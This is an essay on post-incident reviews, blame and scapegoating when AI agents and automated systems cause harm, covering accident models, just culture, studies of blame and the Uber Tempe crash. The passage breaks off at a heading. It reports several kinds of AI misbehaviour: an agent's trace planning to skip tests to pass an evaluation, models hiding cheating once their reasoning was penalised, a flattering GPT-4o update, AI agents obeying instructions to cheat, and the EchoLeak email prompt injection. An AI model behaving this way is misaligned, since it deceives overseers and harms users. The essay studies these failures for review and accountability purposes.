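# Post-incident reviews of autonomous systems: debriefs, accountability and scapegoating

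## What a post-incident review is and how blame enters it

A post-incident review is an organised inquiry into an event that caused harm, or in which a system acted outside the bounds that people had set for it. Either the organisation involved or outsiders can run the review. Airlines, hospitals and chemical plants have held such reviews for decades. Software companies have their own version, the blameless postmortem, which is a written review that assumes staff acted reasonably on what they knew and looks for causes in the system around them. The companies that build self-driving cars and AI agents have inherited these traditions. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, to take actions over many steps without a person approving each one.

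Many organisations also review near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because a near miss can expose the same weakness as an accident without the injuries. International regulators want operators to decide clearly which incidents, including near misses, warrant investigation, according to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), a guide for the energy industry.

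### Three purposes and their questions

A review can serve learning, accountability or defence against liability. An invented case shows how much these purposes differ. A parcel company uses an AI agent to manage deliveries of refrigerated medicine. One of the company's suppliers switches a temperature feed from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The agent misreads 39 degrees Fahrenheit, a normal refrigerator temperature, as 39 degrees Celsius, classes the stock as spoiled and cancels 900 deliveries overnight. The only dispatcher on shift receives an alert among about 200 others and clears it. By morning, patients have missed doses.

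Someone reviewing that night to learn from it would ask how a change of units reached the agent unchecked, why the agent could cancel 900 deliveries without confirmation, and why clearing the alert seemed sensible. Someone concerned with accountability would ask who had a duty to check the feed, whether that person neglected it, and what the company owes the patients. The company's lawyers would ask what a claimant could prove, whether the supplier's contract covers format changes, and which documents the company must hand over.

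All of these questions are legitimate, but they conflict because the answers come from the same witnesses and documents. If the dispatcher explains that everyone on the night shift clears those alerts unread, she gives the learning review its most useful fact. She also gives her manager grounds to discipline her, and a claimant's lawyer evidence that the company tolerated a useless alarm. If she foresees this, she will say less. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) cites a case in which incident reports fell by half after prosecutors pursued air traffic controllers over a near miss. This is a single second-hand figure, but it is consistent with the incentive to withhold information. Organisations face the same incentive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting and sharing what they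 know about AI incidents.

Blame can enter a review with the opening question, before anyone has gathered evidence. Dekker's example is a British heart surgeon who moved to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. He argues that the same deaths would support other accounts. One concerns how hospitals integrate doctors from abroad, and another concerns whether the profession should require regular skill checks, like those pilots take every six months. A third concerns the hospital, which, the surgeon testified, gave him medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff. Each account implies its own remedy, and prosecution addresses only one account. Dekker objects that people who settle early on the criminal account stop looking for the others, though he does not claim that it is false.

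### The steps of a review

Most structured reviews follow roughly the same sequence, and the reviewers' choices at each step can widen the inquiry or narrow it to one person.

Investigators begin by preserving records, ideally before anyone repairs the system, because repairs overwrite evidence and logs expire. In the parcel case they would need the raw temperature feed, the alert queue, the agent's log and the version of the agent that ran that night.

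The reviewers then build a timeline. A good one records what information each person and machine had at each moment, and leaves out what became known later. The starting point strongly affects whose actions the review examines. A timeline that starts with the alert at two in the morning focuses on the dispatcher, while one that starts three weeks earlier, when the supplier emailed a notice of the new format to an address nobody monitored, also brings in the supplier and whoever was responsible for that address.

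Next the reviewers hear those involved. Often this takes the form of a debrief, a structured discussion held soon after the event. The US Army's after-action review supplied the questions that many other organisations now use:

- What did we intend to happen?
- What actually happened?
- Why did the two differ?
- What should we keep doing, and what should we change?

None of the four questions is about who was at fault. The third can still become a question about fault if a manager with power over the participants chairs the session, which is one reason to keep debriefs separate from disciplinary interviews. Reviewers also have to resist hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it has occurred. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* starts from the assumption that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. It teaches students that listing what a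 person should have done does not explain why the person did something else.

The reviewers use the timeline and the interviews to identify contributing factors, which are conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful. They can test each candidate by asking what would have happened without it. For example, someone might have read the alert if a second dispatcher had been on shift, and a limit of twenty cancellations an hour would have meant that only twenty deliveries were cancelled before a person had to look. These conclusions are called system findings because they locate causes in design, procedures, incentives or management decisions.

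The last two steps are to recommend changes and to check that someone made them. Reminding dispatchers to read alerts takes almost no effort, but they still have two hundred alerts on the screen. Limiting cancellations requires engineering time, a deadline and someone responsible for the work. Months later, someone outside the team should try to exceed the limit to check that it works.

### What a single root cause leaves out

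Reviewers often look for a single root cause of an incident. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides call the appeal of doing so "root cause seduction". According to the slides, a single cause gives an illusion of control and usually turns out to be an operator's error or a technical fault, so the organisation fixes symptoms and leaves the process that produced them in place. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) points out that reviewers' findings depend partly on the accident model they use. Two models have been particularly influential.

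The first comes from the British psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) separates active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes, breaches of procedure) by people in direct contact with the system. Their effect is immediate and usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years. These decisions need not have been mistaken at the time. They do harm by creating conditions that provoke errors, such as time pressure, understaffing and poor equipment, and by leaving lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts.

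Reason pictures the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually requires holes in several slices to line up. In the parcel case, the active failure is that the dispatcher cleared the alert, and the latent conditions are the flood of alerts, the lone night shift and the agent's unlimited permission to cancel. The distinction is useful because anyone who looked could have found the latent conditions before the incident, whereas it is hard to predict which dispatcher will miss which alert.

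The model still treats an accident as a breach of barriers, but some accidents happen while every barrier works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to account for these accidents. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, issues actions to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller acts on a process model, its picture of the process's current state. Safety means keeping the whole system within certain constraints, such as a maximum reactor pressure. Losses occur when the parts interact in a way that violates a constraint, often because a controller's process model doesn't match reality. The feedback may have been wrong, late or missing, or the model may have been flawed from the start.

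Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic device closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, as its designers intended, but this trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could handle and the reactor exploded, although no protective device had failed. The operators had raised the heat when it was already too high and had not responded to alarms, and Leveson thinks most accident reports would stop there. She asks what the operators believed. They expected alarms during a restart and thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was climbing. Like the plant's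 designers, they believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. This had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites without an explosion.

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, is the review method that Leveson derived from STAMP. For every controller, from the front line up to the regulator, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, the unsafe control actions it took, the context in which it took them, and the flaws in its process model. MIT OpenCourseWare applies this method to Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 attempted to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, which was too short for the aircraft. The aircraft had no faults. The pilots did not check their compass heading against the runway, and they chatted for 40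 seconds when the rules forbade it. But construction had changed the taxi route shown on their chart. The airport had faxed a notice of the change to the airline, but under the airline's procedures it was left out of the crew's flight papers. One tired air traffic controller was handling both tower and radar, because the guidance to staff them separately had been given only verbally and the facility's requests for more staff had gone unanswered. The label "pilot error" would accurately describe the pilots' part in the accident but would omit the rest of the analysis.

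In the parcel case, a reviewer using CAST would notice that the feed, the agent and the alert system all worked as their makers intended. In the agent's process model, the stock was warm. In the dispatcher's, night alerts were noise, and in her managers', presumably, a human was watching. If the reviewers recorded "wrong units" as the root cause, the company would correct the units, but a feed that went blank or froze could trigger the same mass cancellation a month later.

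Leveson is advocating her own method, and she acknowledges that scientific comparisons of her tools with older ones have only begun. An analysis that covers every level up to the regulator can leave managers with fifty findings and little idea which to act on first. Her account of Moerdijk has gaps because the original investigators were looking for failures and did not ask the designers why they had made certain choices. Reviewers therefore have to choose their model before the interviews, while they can still ask the questions it requires.

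### When the actor is an AI agent

Ezell and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI agents. Drawing on aviation's "human factors" methods, which trace an accident from organisational practice down to individual error, they sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes. The table shows each class alongside the parcel case and the main records relevant to it.

| Class of factor | What it covers | In the parcel case | Main records |
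|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, meaning the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools | No code checks incoming readings for plausibility | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | How people defined the task, which tools the agent had, what information reached it | Units changed without notice; unlimited power to cancel | User prompts, outside information, the state and errors of each tool |
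| Cognitive error | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action | The agent treats Fahrenheit as Celsius | Reasoning traces, the agent's responses and actions |

The three researchers use "cognitive" to mean observable flaws in behaviour, without claiming that an agent has a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and they arise from the other two classes. A review that stops at "the agent misread the temperature" therefore leaves the underlying causes unexamined, as does one that stops at "operator error". Finding those causes can be hard even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

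Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need three kinds of record: activity logs, documentation of the system together with access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, since a filter or connecting code may have caused the problem. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Without such logs, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway, two faults that need different repairs.

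Developers keep such records for a limited time, if at all. When the three researchers wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If an incident surfaces after two months, investigators may have no log to read. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so unless a law compels disclosure, an outside investigator depends on the goodwill of a party whose conduct is in question.

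Many agents produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, a running text in which the model works through the task before it acts. Investigators can find false assumptions there, and sometimes open plans to cheat. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to pass by skipping the software tests. However, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues caution, and training can make the mismatch worse. They cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led the models to hide the misbehaviour. A trace that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, especially where the developer has trained against incriminating traces. Explanations that an agent gives afterwards are even weaker evidence, because the model generates them as new text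 in response to a question, and the wording of the question can steer them.

Investigators can get firmer evidence by reconstructing the incident. If the developer has kept the same model version, settings and inputs, investigators can run the agent again many times, change one condition and see whether the behaviour changes, which they couldn't do with a human dispatcher. In the parcel case, they could restore the Celsius feed or add a line stating the units.

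### Just culture and its disputed line

Reviews depend on people volunteering what went wrong, and people volunteer less if they could lose their jobs for being honest. But complete immunity would also protect people who were drunk or reckless. The usual compromise is just culture, a policy that protects honest error, so that people report it, and reserves punishment for reckless or malicious acts. Reason regards it as the basis of the trust on which reporting depends, and defines it as a shared understanding of which actions are blameless and which are blameworthy. He expects few to be blameworthy, and cites work on aviation maintenance in which about 90 per cent of quality lapses were judged blameless. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adopted a similar rule that protects acts "commensurate with" a person's experience and training but excludes gross negligence, wilful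 violations and destructive acts.

Reviewers commonly use the substitution test to decide whether someone deserves blame. They ask whether another competent person, in the same position and with the same information, would probably have done the same. If so, punishing this person will achieve little, because the next one is likely to make the same error. James Reason similarly observed that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved. The test doesn't reveal when a whole workforce has drifted into a bad habit. In that case, reviewers who use it are right to clear the individual, and their finding is the shared habit.

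Dekker rejects the idea that a line between culpable and blameless acts exists to be found. He examines the questions in the decision trees that organisations use to draw it, which derive from Reason's work. One is whether the person intended the outcome, but almost nobody does, and prosecutors charge people regardless. Another is whether the person knowingly broke a procedure, but skilled workers adapt procedures all the time because no rulebook fits every situation, and calling this a "violation" presumes that the rule was right. A third is whether the training was deficient, but training that looks deficient from one position can be above the industry's standard from another. Definitions of negligence add more terms that need interpreting, such as "reasonable" care and "normal" standards. Dekker concludes that people judge culpability after the event, and that the important question is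 who has the power to make that judgement. He gives the example of a European directive that barred states from prosecuting people who report incidents except in cases of gross negligence, but let the courts of those same states decide what counts as gross negligence.

Dekker grants that the line can be drawn, and any organisation that employs people will sometimes have to draw it. But he establishes that the choice of judge matters as much as the wording of the policy. An employer who decides whether a dispatcher was reckless is also deciding whether the staffing budget comes under scrutiny. In an interview with PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, he said that just culture, particularly in America, is typically used to hold employees accountable while keeping safety information flowing. However, the decision tree is not limited to front-line staff, and reviewers can put the same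 questions to the manager who refused a second dispatcher.

He also separates backward-looking accountability, which identifies and punishes whoever did wrong, from forward-looking accountability, which establishes what has to change and who is responsible for changing it. The second is more useful for safety, but it doesn't give victims the acknowledgment they may want when someone has acted badly.

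### Telling accountability from scapegoating

Scapegoating means blaming someone or something more than their control over the event warrants, so that other causes are investigated less or not at all. Holding an individual to account is not in itself scapegoating. A safety driver who sleeps at the wheel or an engineer who knowingly switches off a safeguard may deserve a penalty, and a review that left this out would lose the trust of the people harmed.

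A working test has three parts:

1. Did the person have the information, the time and the authority to prevent the harm?
2. Does the substitution test clear them?
3. Did inquiry continue after they were named?

The dispatcher had a few seconds to deal with an alert that did not mention units and, in this example, no power to halt the agent. Other dispatchers cleared the same alerts every night. If the company dismisses her and closes the file, it has made her a scapegoat. She would also fit what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. If she had muted all alerts to watch a film, the first two answers would go against her and discipline would be fair. The third question would stay open, because one employee could mute every alert without anyone noticing. If the company punished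 her and ignored that, it would be using a justified penalty to end the inquiry, and she would be carrying the blame for the missing safeguard as well as for her own conduct.

Suppliers can be scapegoats too, and so can the agent itself. The firm that changed its temperature feed may have broken its contract, but it had no say in how many deliveries the agent could cancel. As far as anyone knows, the agent cannot be wronged in the way the dispatcher can, so blaming it harms the inquiry instead. "The AI malfunctioned" sounds like a technical finding, but it leaves out the people who granted the permission, chose the limits or skipped the test. If the company replaces the model because of that explanation, the new one will receive the same feed and have the same power to cancel.

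## Why organisations and the public blame one person

The parcel company could end the matter by dismissing its dispatcher only if patients, journalists and regulators accepted that the dispatcher was to blame. People often accept such explanations, partly because of how they judge accidents and partly because organisations gain by promoting them.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. This can happen without anyone planning it, as a result of how designers split control between people and machines and how journalists report the accident.

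One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened correctly but jammed open, and water drained out through it. Backup pipes could not replace the water, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators had to infer the water level from a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

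Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission on the accident recommended better design of controls, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish contrasts this with the conduct of the plant's managers, who had kept the reactor running although the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks. Workers also had orders to test the valves in a way that saved the managers time and money.

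Her other case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The cockpit's design made his error harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. Once the nose had risen far enough, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, brought the reading back into range and set the warning off again. French investigators described a combination of causes, but American news reports led with the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its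 story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish points out that in certification, regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot that hands a confusing situation to a startled crew has therefore met its specification, and only the pilot can formally have failed. Yet decades of human factors research had found that when people monitor automation, their attention drifts and their manual skills decay. A company can create the same arrangement by appointing an employee to supervise an AI agent, even if no one could do the job.

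Elish shows that moral crumple zones can form, but not how often, since she studies only two cases and selected them because they fit the idea. She examines public perceptions, mainly American ones, and relies largely on headlines and official reports. She does not claim to offer a new explanation of the accidents, and she leaves legal liability aside. The Air France pilots are a weaker example than the Three Mile Island operators, because she accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover the aircraft, whereas the operators' instruments misled them.

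Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the machine led to massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Elish argues that the manufacturer was blamed instead of the technicians for two reasons. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already placed the fault elsewhere. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes news at once and they appear to have been able to stop it, as with the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

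### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

People usually judge an operator when they already know how the event ended. The classic evidence of the resulting hindsight bias comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave groups of 80 to 100 students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A fifth of the students read only the passage. The rest also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true, although three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

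In one group, students who had read no outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, and students who had read that the British won gave them 57 per cent. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts students thought mattered. They considered the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" important if they believed the British had won, and rather irrelevant if they believed the Gurkhas had. In a follow-up experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the result, and they overestimated what they would have known without it.

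Hindsight may do more damage in a review by changing which facts seem relevant than by changing how probable the outcome seems. A reviewer who knows that patients missed their doses will see one cleared alert as the decisive signal of the night, although at two in the morning it was one of about 200. The size of the effect is less certain than the experiment's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, and two failures, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025.

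Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly, even when they know the true odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8 per cent of patients. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was a success.

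The students knew the same odds as the physician, so the death was no evidence of how good the choice was. The sample was very small, at 20 people, and each person saw both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), repeated the experiment with 692 people, showed the good and bad outcomes to different participants, and again found the bias.

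Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who cannot tell what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision. They also remark that nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. This puts the dispatcher at a disadvantage, because her colleagues cleared the same alerts on other nights, when no medicine was lost, and no one reviewed their decisions.

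### Who gets the blame when a person and a machine share control

These two biases help explain why observers are harsh, but not why they blame a person when a machine was also involved. Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) tested this with fictional crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. One driver steers, and a second monitors and can override the first. Either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility out of 100.

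When only one of the two drivers made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, and it mattered little whether the driver was human or machine. When both made mistakes, the first by failing to swerve and the second by failing to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, though the size of the gap varied greatly.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
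|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description of the crash | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description of the crash | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

People seem to blame a machine less when a human is monitoring it. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to swerve scored 75.6, while the machine in a car with a human monitor scored 59.5 for the same failure. Awad and Levine infer that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers and that federal safety rules may have to make up for it. Their largest study gives that inference little support. It repeated the fourth study's design on a nationally representative sample, and the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6. The direction held in 33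 of 40 demographic subgroups, but a difference this small probably wouldn't often change a verdict.

An experiment by Niek Beckers and colleagues at Delft University of Technology bears more directly on Elish's claim, because it also covered how much control participants thought the driver had. The university's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash. The researchers call this mismatch a culpability gap.

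Other experiments suggest the opposite. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes of partly automated cars, some caused by the automation and some by the human driver. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants assigned more blame when the automation caused the crash, directed that blame at the system and its manufacturer, and wanted more compensation for the victim. They also judged these crashes more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu's team named this pattern "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggested that crashes caused by machines provoke stronger negative feelings, such as anger, which increase blame.

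In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied people who hand a task to a machine. They had 149 people at a German university solve visual puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's payment. Some could delegate to a fellow participant, others to an algorithm that made errors at the same rate. The people affected could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 4 euros, depending on the choice and its result.

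Even after failures, participants gave small rewards on average. They gave 12.96 units to someone whose algorithm had failed and 8.53 to someone whose own answers had failed. With a human delegate the figures were 8.26 and 7.29, a difference that chance could easily produce. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to escape punishment, but the evidence is thin. The difference for the algorithm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The researchers tested the two differences separately and did not report a direct test of whether the algorithm gave more protection than the human delegate. Its apparent advantage over the human delegate was about 3.5 units, or 35 cents. Participants did not seem to anticipate this advantage either, since 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could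 also be due to chance.

Much of the conflict between these experiments comes from their different designs. Liu's participants compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a human, while Awad and Levine's participants divided blame between two drivers who had both failed. The public could therefore be angrier about machine errors in general and still blame the human as soon as it learns that one was supposed to intervene. Some disagreement remains, because Awad and Levine found little difference between humans and machines even when only one had erred.

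The machine's apparent independence probably affects blame as well. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) contrasts autonomous robots with those that people see only as tools under human control. However, research reviewed by Feier and colleagues found that people blame a human who monitors an AI system less than a human who works without one. This is compatible with Elish's argument, because a monitor can receive less blame than a lone operator but still more than her limited control warrants.

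Most of these studies use invented car crashes, and none of them settles how people judge a company whose AI agents work alongside its staff. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham note that researchers know little about cases in which a human and a machine each act autonomously, and they ran three studies with 628 participants to investigate them. Companies can influence how the public sees an incident. The parcel company could describe its agent as a tool that the dispatcher was supervising, or as an autonomous system that behaved unpredictably. Both descriptions would be partly true, and neither would draw attention to the manager who allowed unlimited cancellations.

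### What the organisation gains

Decision-makers can shift blame to a subordinate who had no real influence. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which people escaped some of the blame for an unpopular choice by delegating it to someone who was effectively powerless.

Companies also have to consider investors. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* (Gangloff, Connelly and Shook, 2016) studies how investors react when a company replaces its chief executive after wrongdoing. The change can be a useful signal even if the departing executive did not cause the wrongdoing, because investors can see a new chief executive much more easily than a repaired control system. Chief executives are an imperfect comparison for dispatchers and test drivers, though, because they have wide control over what their companies do. Replacing one is therefore often fair, and a rise in the share price would not in itself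 show that the company had found a scapegoat.

Mark Forkner was much further down the hierarchy, as Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing settled a criminal fraud charge in January 2021, and the settlement attributed the deception of regulators to two of its technical pilots. Prosecutors then charged Forkner with misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about the software. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had expanded what the software could do. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022, by which time no other individual had faced charges over the aircraft.

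The acquittal means the jury had reasonable doubt about the fraud charges against Forkner. It does not prove that Boeing set out to make him a scapegoat, and the government, not Boeing, decided to prosecute. But even a conviction would have left the main engineering question unanswered, because Forkner could not have explained why Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor.

A company can reach the same result through ordinary cost-cutting. Suppose, using invented figures, that blaming one person costs a firm 1 and leaves a 30 per cent chance that the incident will recur. A system finding and the repairs that follow cost 20 and cut the chance to 10 per cent. A repeat would cost society 200, of which the firm would bear 50. The immediate cost plus the expected cost of a repeat is then 16 for the firm if it blames one person and 25 if it makes a system finding. For society, the totals are 61 and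 40.

| Whose costs count | Blame one person | System finding | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, bearing 50 of a repeat | 1 + 0.30 × 50 = 16 | 20 + 0.10 × 50 = 25 | Blame one person |
| Society | 1 + 0.30 × 200 = 61 | 20 + 0.10 × 200 = 40 | System finding |
| The firm, bearing all 200 | 61 | 40 | System finding |
| The firm, bearing all 200, if the finding adds 30 in legal exposure | 61 | 40 + 30 = 70 | Blame one person |

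With these figures, the firm prefers the system finding once its own share of a repeat exceeds 95, a little under half of the total harm. Making firms pay for the damage they cause therefore seems a complete remedy only if the finding can't be used as evidence against them. If that use adds 30 to the firm's exposure, its share would have to exceed 245, which is more than the whole harm. Much of that 30 would be compensation the firm paid to its victims, so the exposure changes the firm's choice without making the finding much worse for society. This is the reasoning behind rules that keep safety findings out of court.

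The sums understate how much blame harms society because they leave out the damage to the person blamed and the reports that frightened colleagues may withhold afterwards. They also treat the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, the manager who commissions the review may be the one who refused to pay for a second dispatcher, and a finding of systemic fault would hurt that manager far more than the shareholders.

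### When nobody answers

An organisation can also fail in the opposite way, by holding nobody responsible for the harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described one way this can happen, which he called the responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could know and control what it would do. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control a particular act, so nobody seems to meet that condition.

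The argument is strongest for individual acts. Perhaps no one could have predicted that the parcel agent would read 39 as a Celsius temperature. But the people who gave it unlimited power to cancel can still answer for that decision, because they did not need to foresee that particular error to set a limit.

An accountability gap can also arise when many people each had a small part in the outcome. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed this "problem of many hands" among four barriers to accountability in computing. The others are accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own their products without being liable for them. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example of many hands. The technicians avoided blame, but a New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake", and responsibility was hard to trace among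 several programmers and executives.

Blaming a "rogue" AI agent can have the same effect. The agent's instructions are worth checking first, although the explanation is tempting because agents do sometimes act against them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* compared human and machine agents who received written instructions from another person. When told to cheat fully, the machines overwhelmingly complied, while the humans were much more likely to refuse and act honestly, even though complying paid better. An organisation that replaces staff with agents may therefore lose people who would have refused. If harm follows, a reviewer who accepts the "rogue" explanation without reading the prompts could miss an instruction that a human employee would have rejected.

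Some scholars would sanction the machine. *'Hard AI Crime'* argues for treating AI agents that commit crimes as purely economic reasoners and designing disincentives to suit. Such disincentives would be a design measure that might change the conduct of an agent built to weigh them, but they would not compensate anyone, and people would still have chosen the agent's goals.

Feier and colleagues summarise the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap". Danaher holds that people instinctively look for a culprit when they perceive harm, and that harm done by robots gives them no proper target, which raises the risk of scapegoating. As a possible example, Feier and colleagues mention people in Arizona who attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers with no connection to the death in Tempe. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld replies that the impulse does not justify retribution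 against a machine, because a machine is not an eligible target for moral blame. His reply does not resolve Danaher's practical worry, since a frustrated public may still blame the nearest employee.

### Arguments for and against punishment

Punishment can still be legitimate. People may take less care if they expect no penalty for carelessness, and Feier and colleagues cite research which found that punishment deters much more strongly than blame alone. Baron and Hershey give reasons for heavier penalties when the harm is greater, even though this resembles outcome bias. Outsiders can rarely establish exactly what someone knew, so they can use severe harm as some evidence of how negligent the person was. A consistent rule also sets a clear precedent for others.

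Victims may also reasonably want a named person to admit a wrong and face consequences for it. A patient who missed a dose, for example, may find "alert design" an evasive explanation. An organisation that responds to every death with a list of contributing factors will look as though it has arranged for nobody to be responsible, and in some cases this will be true.

Punishment deters only what people can choose. The threat of dismissal can stop a dispatcher from watching a film on shift, but it cannot stop her from accidentally overlooking one alert in 200, and it would not have put the missing unit on her screen. The fall in air traffic incident reports that Dekker cites suggests that the threat also deters witnesses from telling reviewers what happened.

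That silence does more harm when witnesses know things that no record shows. With AI agents, logs can supply some of what investigators in hospitals and aviation must learn from people's memories, so a frightened witness may be less of an obstacle to learning what the agent did. But a log will not record why a night shift stopped reading alerts, or what a manager said when someone asked for a second dispatcher. Penalties for destroying records or lying to investigators largely avoid the conflict between punishment and learning, because they make concealment more dangerous than admitting a mistake.

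## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. She was the only person criminally charged. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency. The NTSB worked from the car's logs and from video of the road and of Vasquez.

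### The last six seconds

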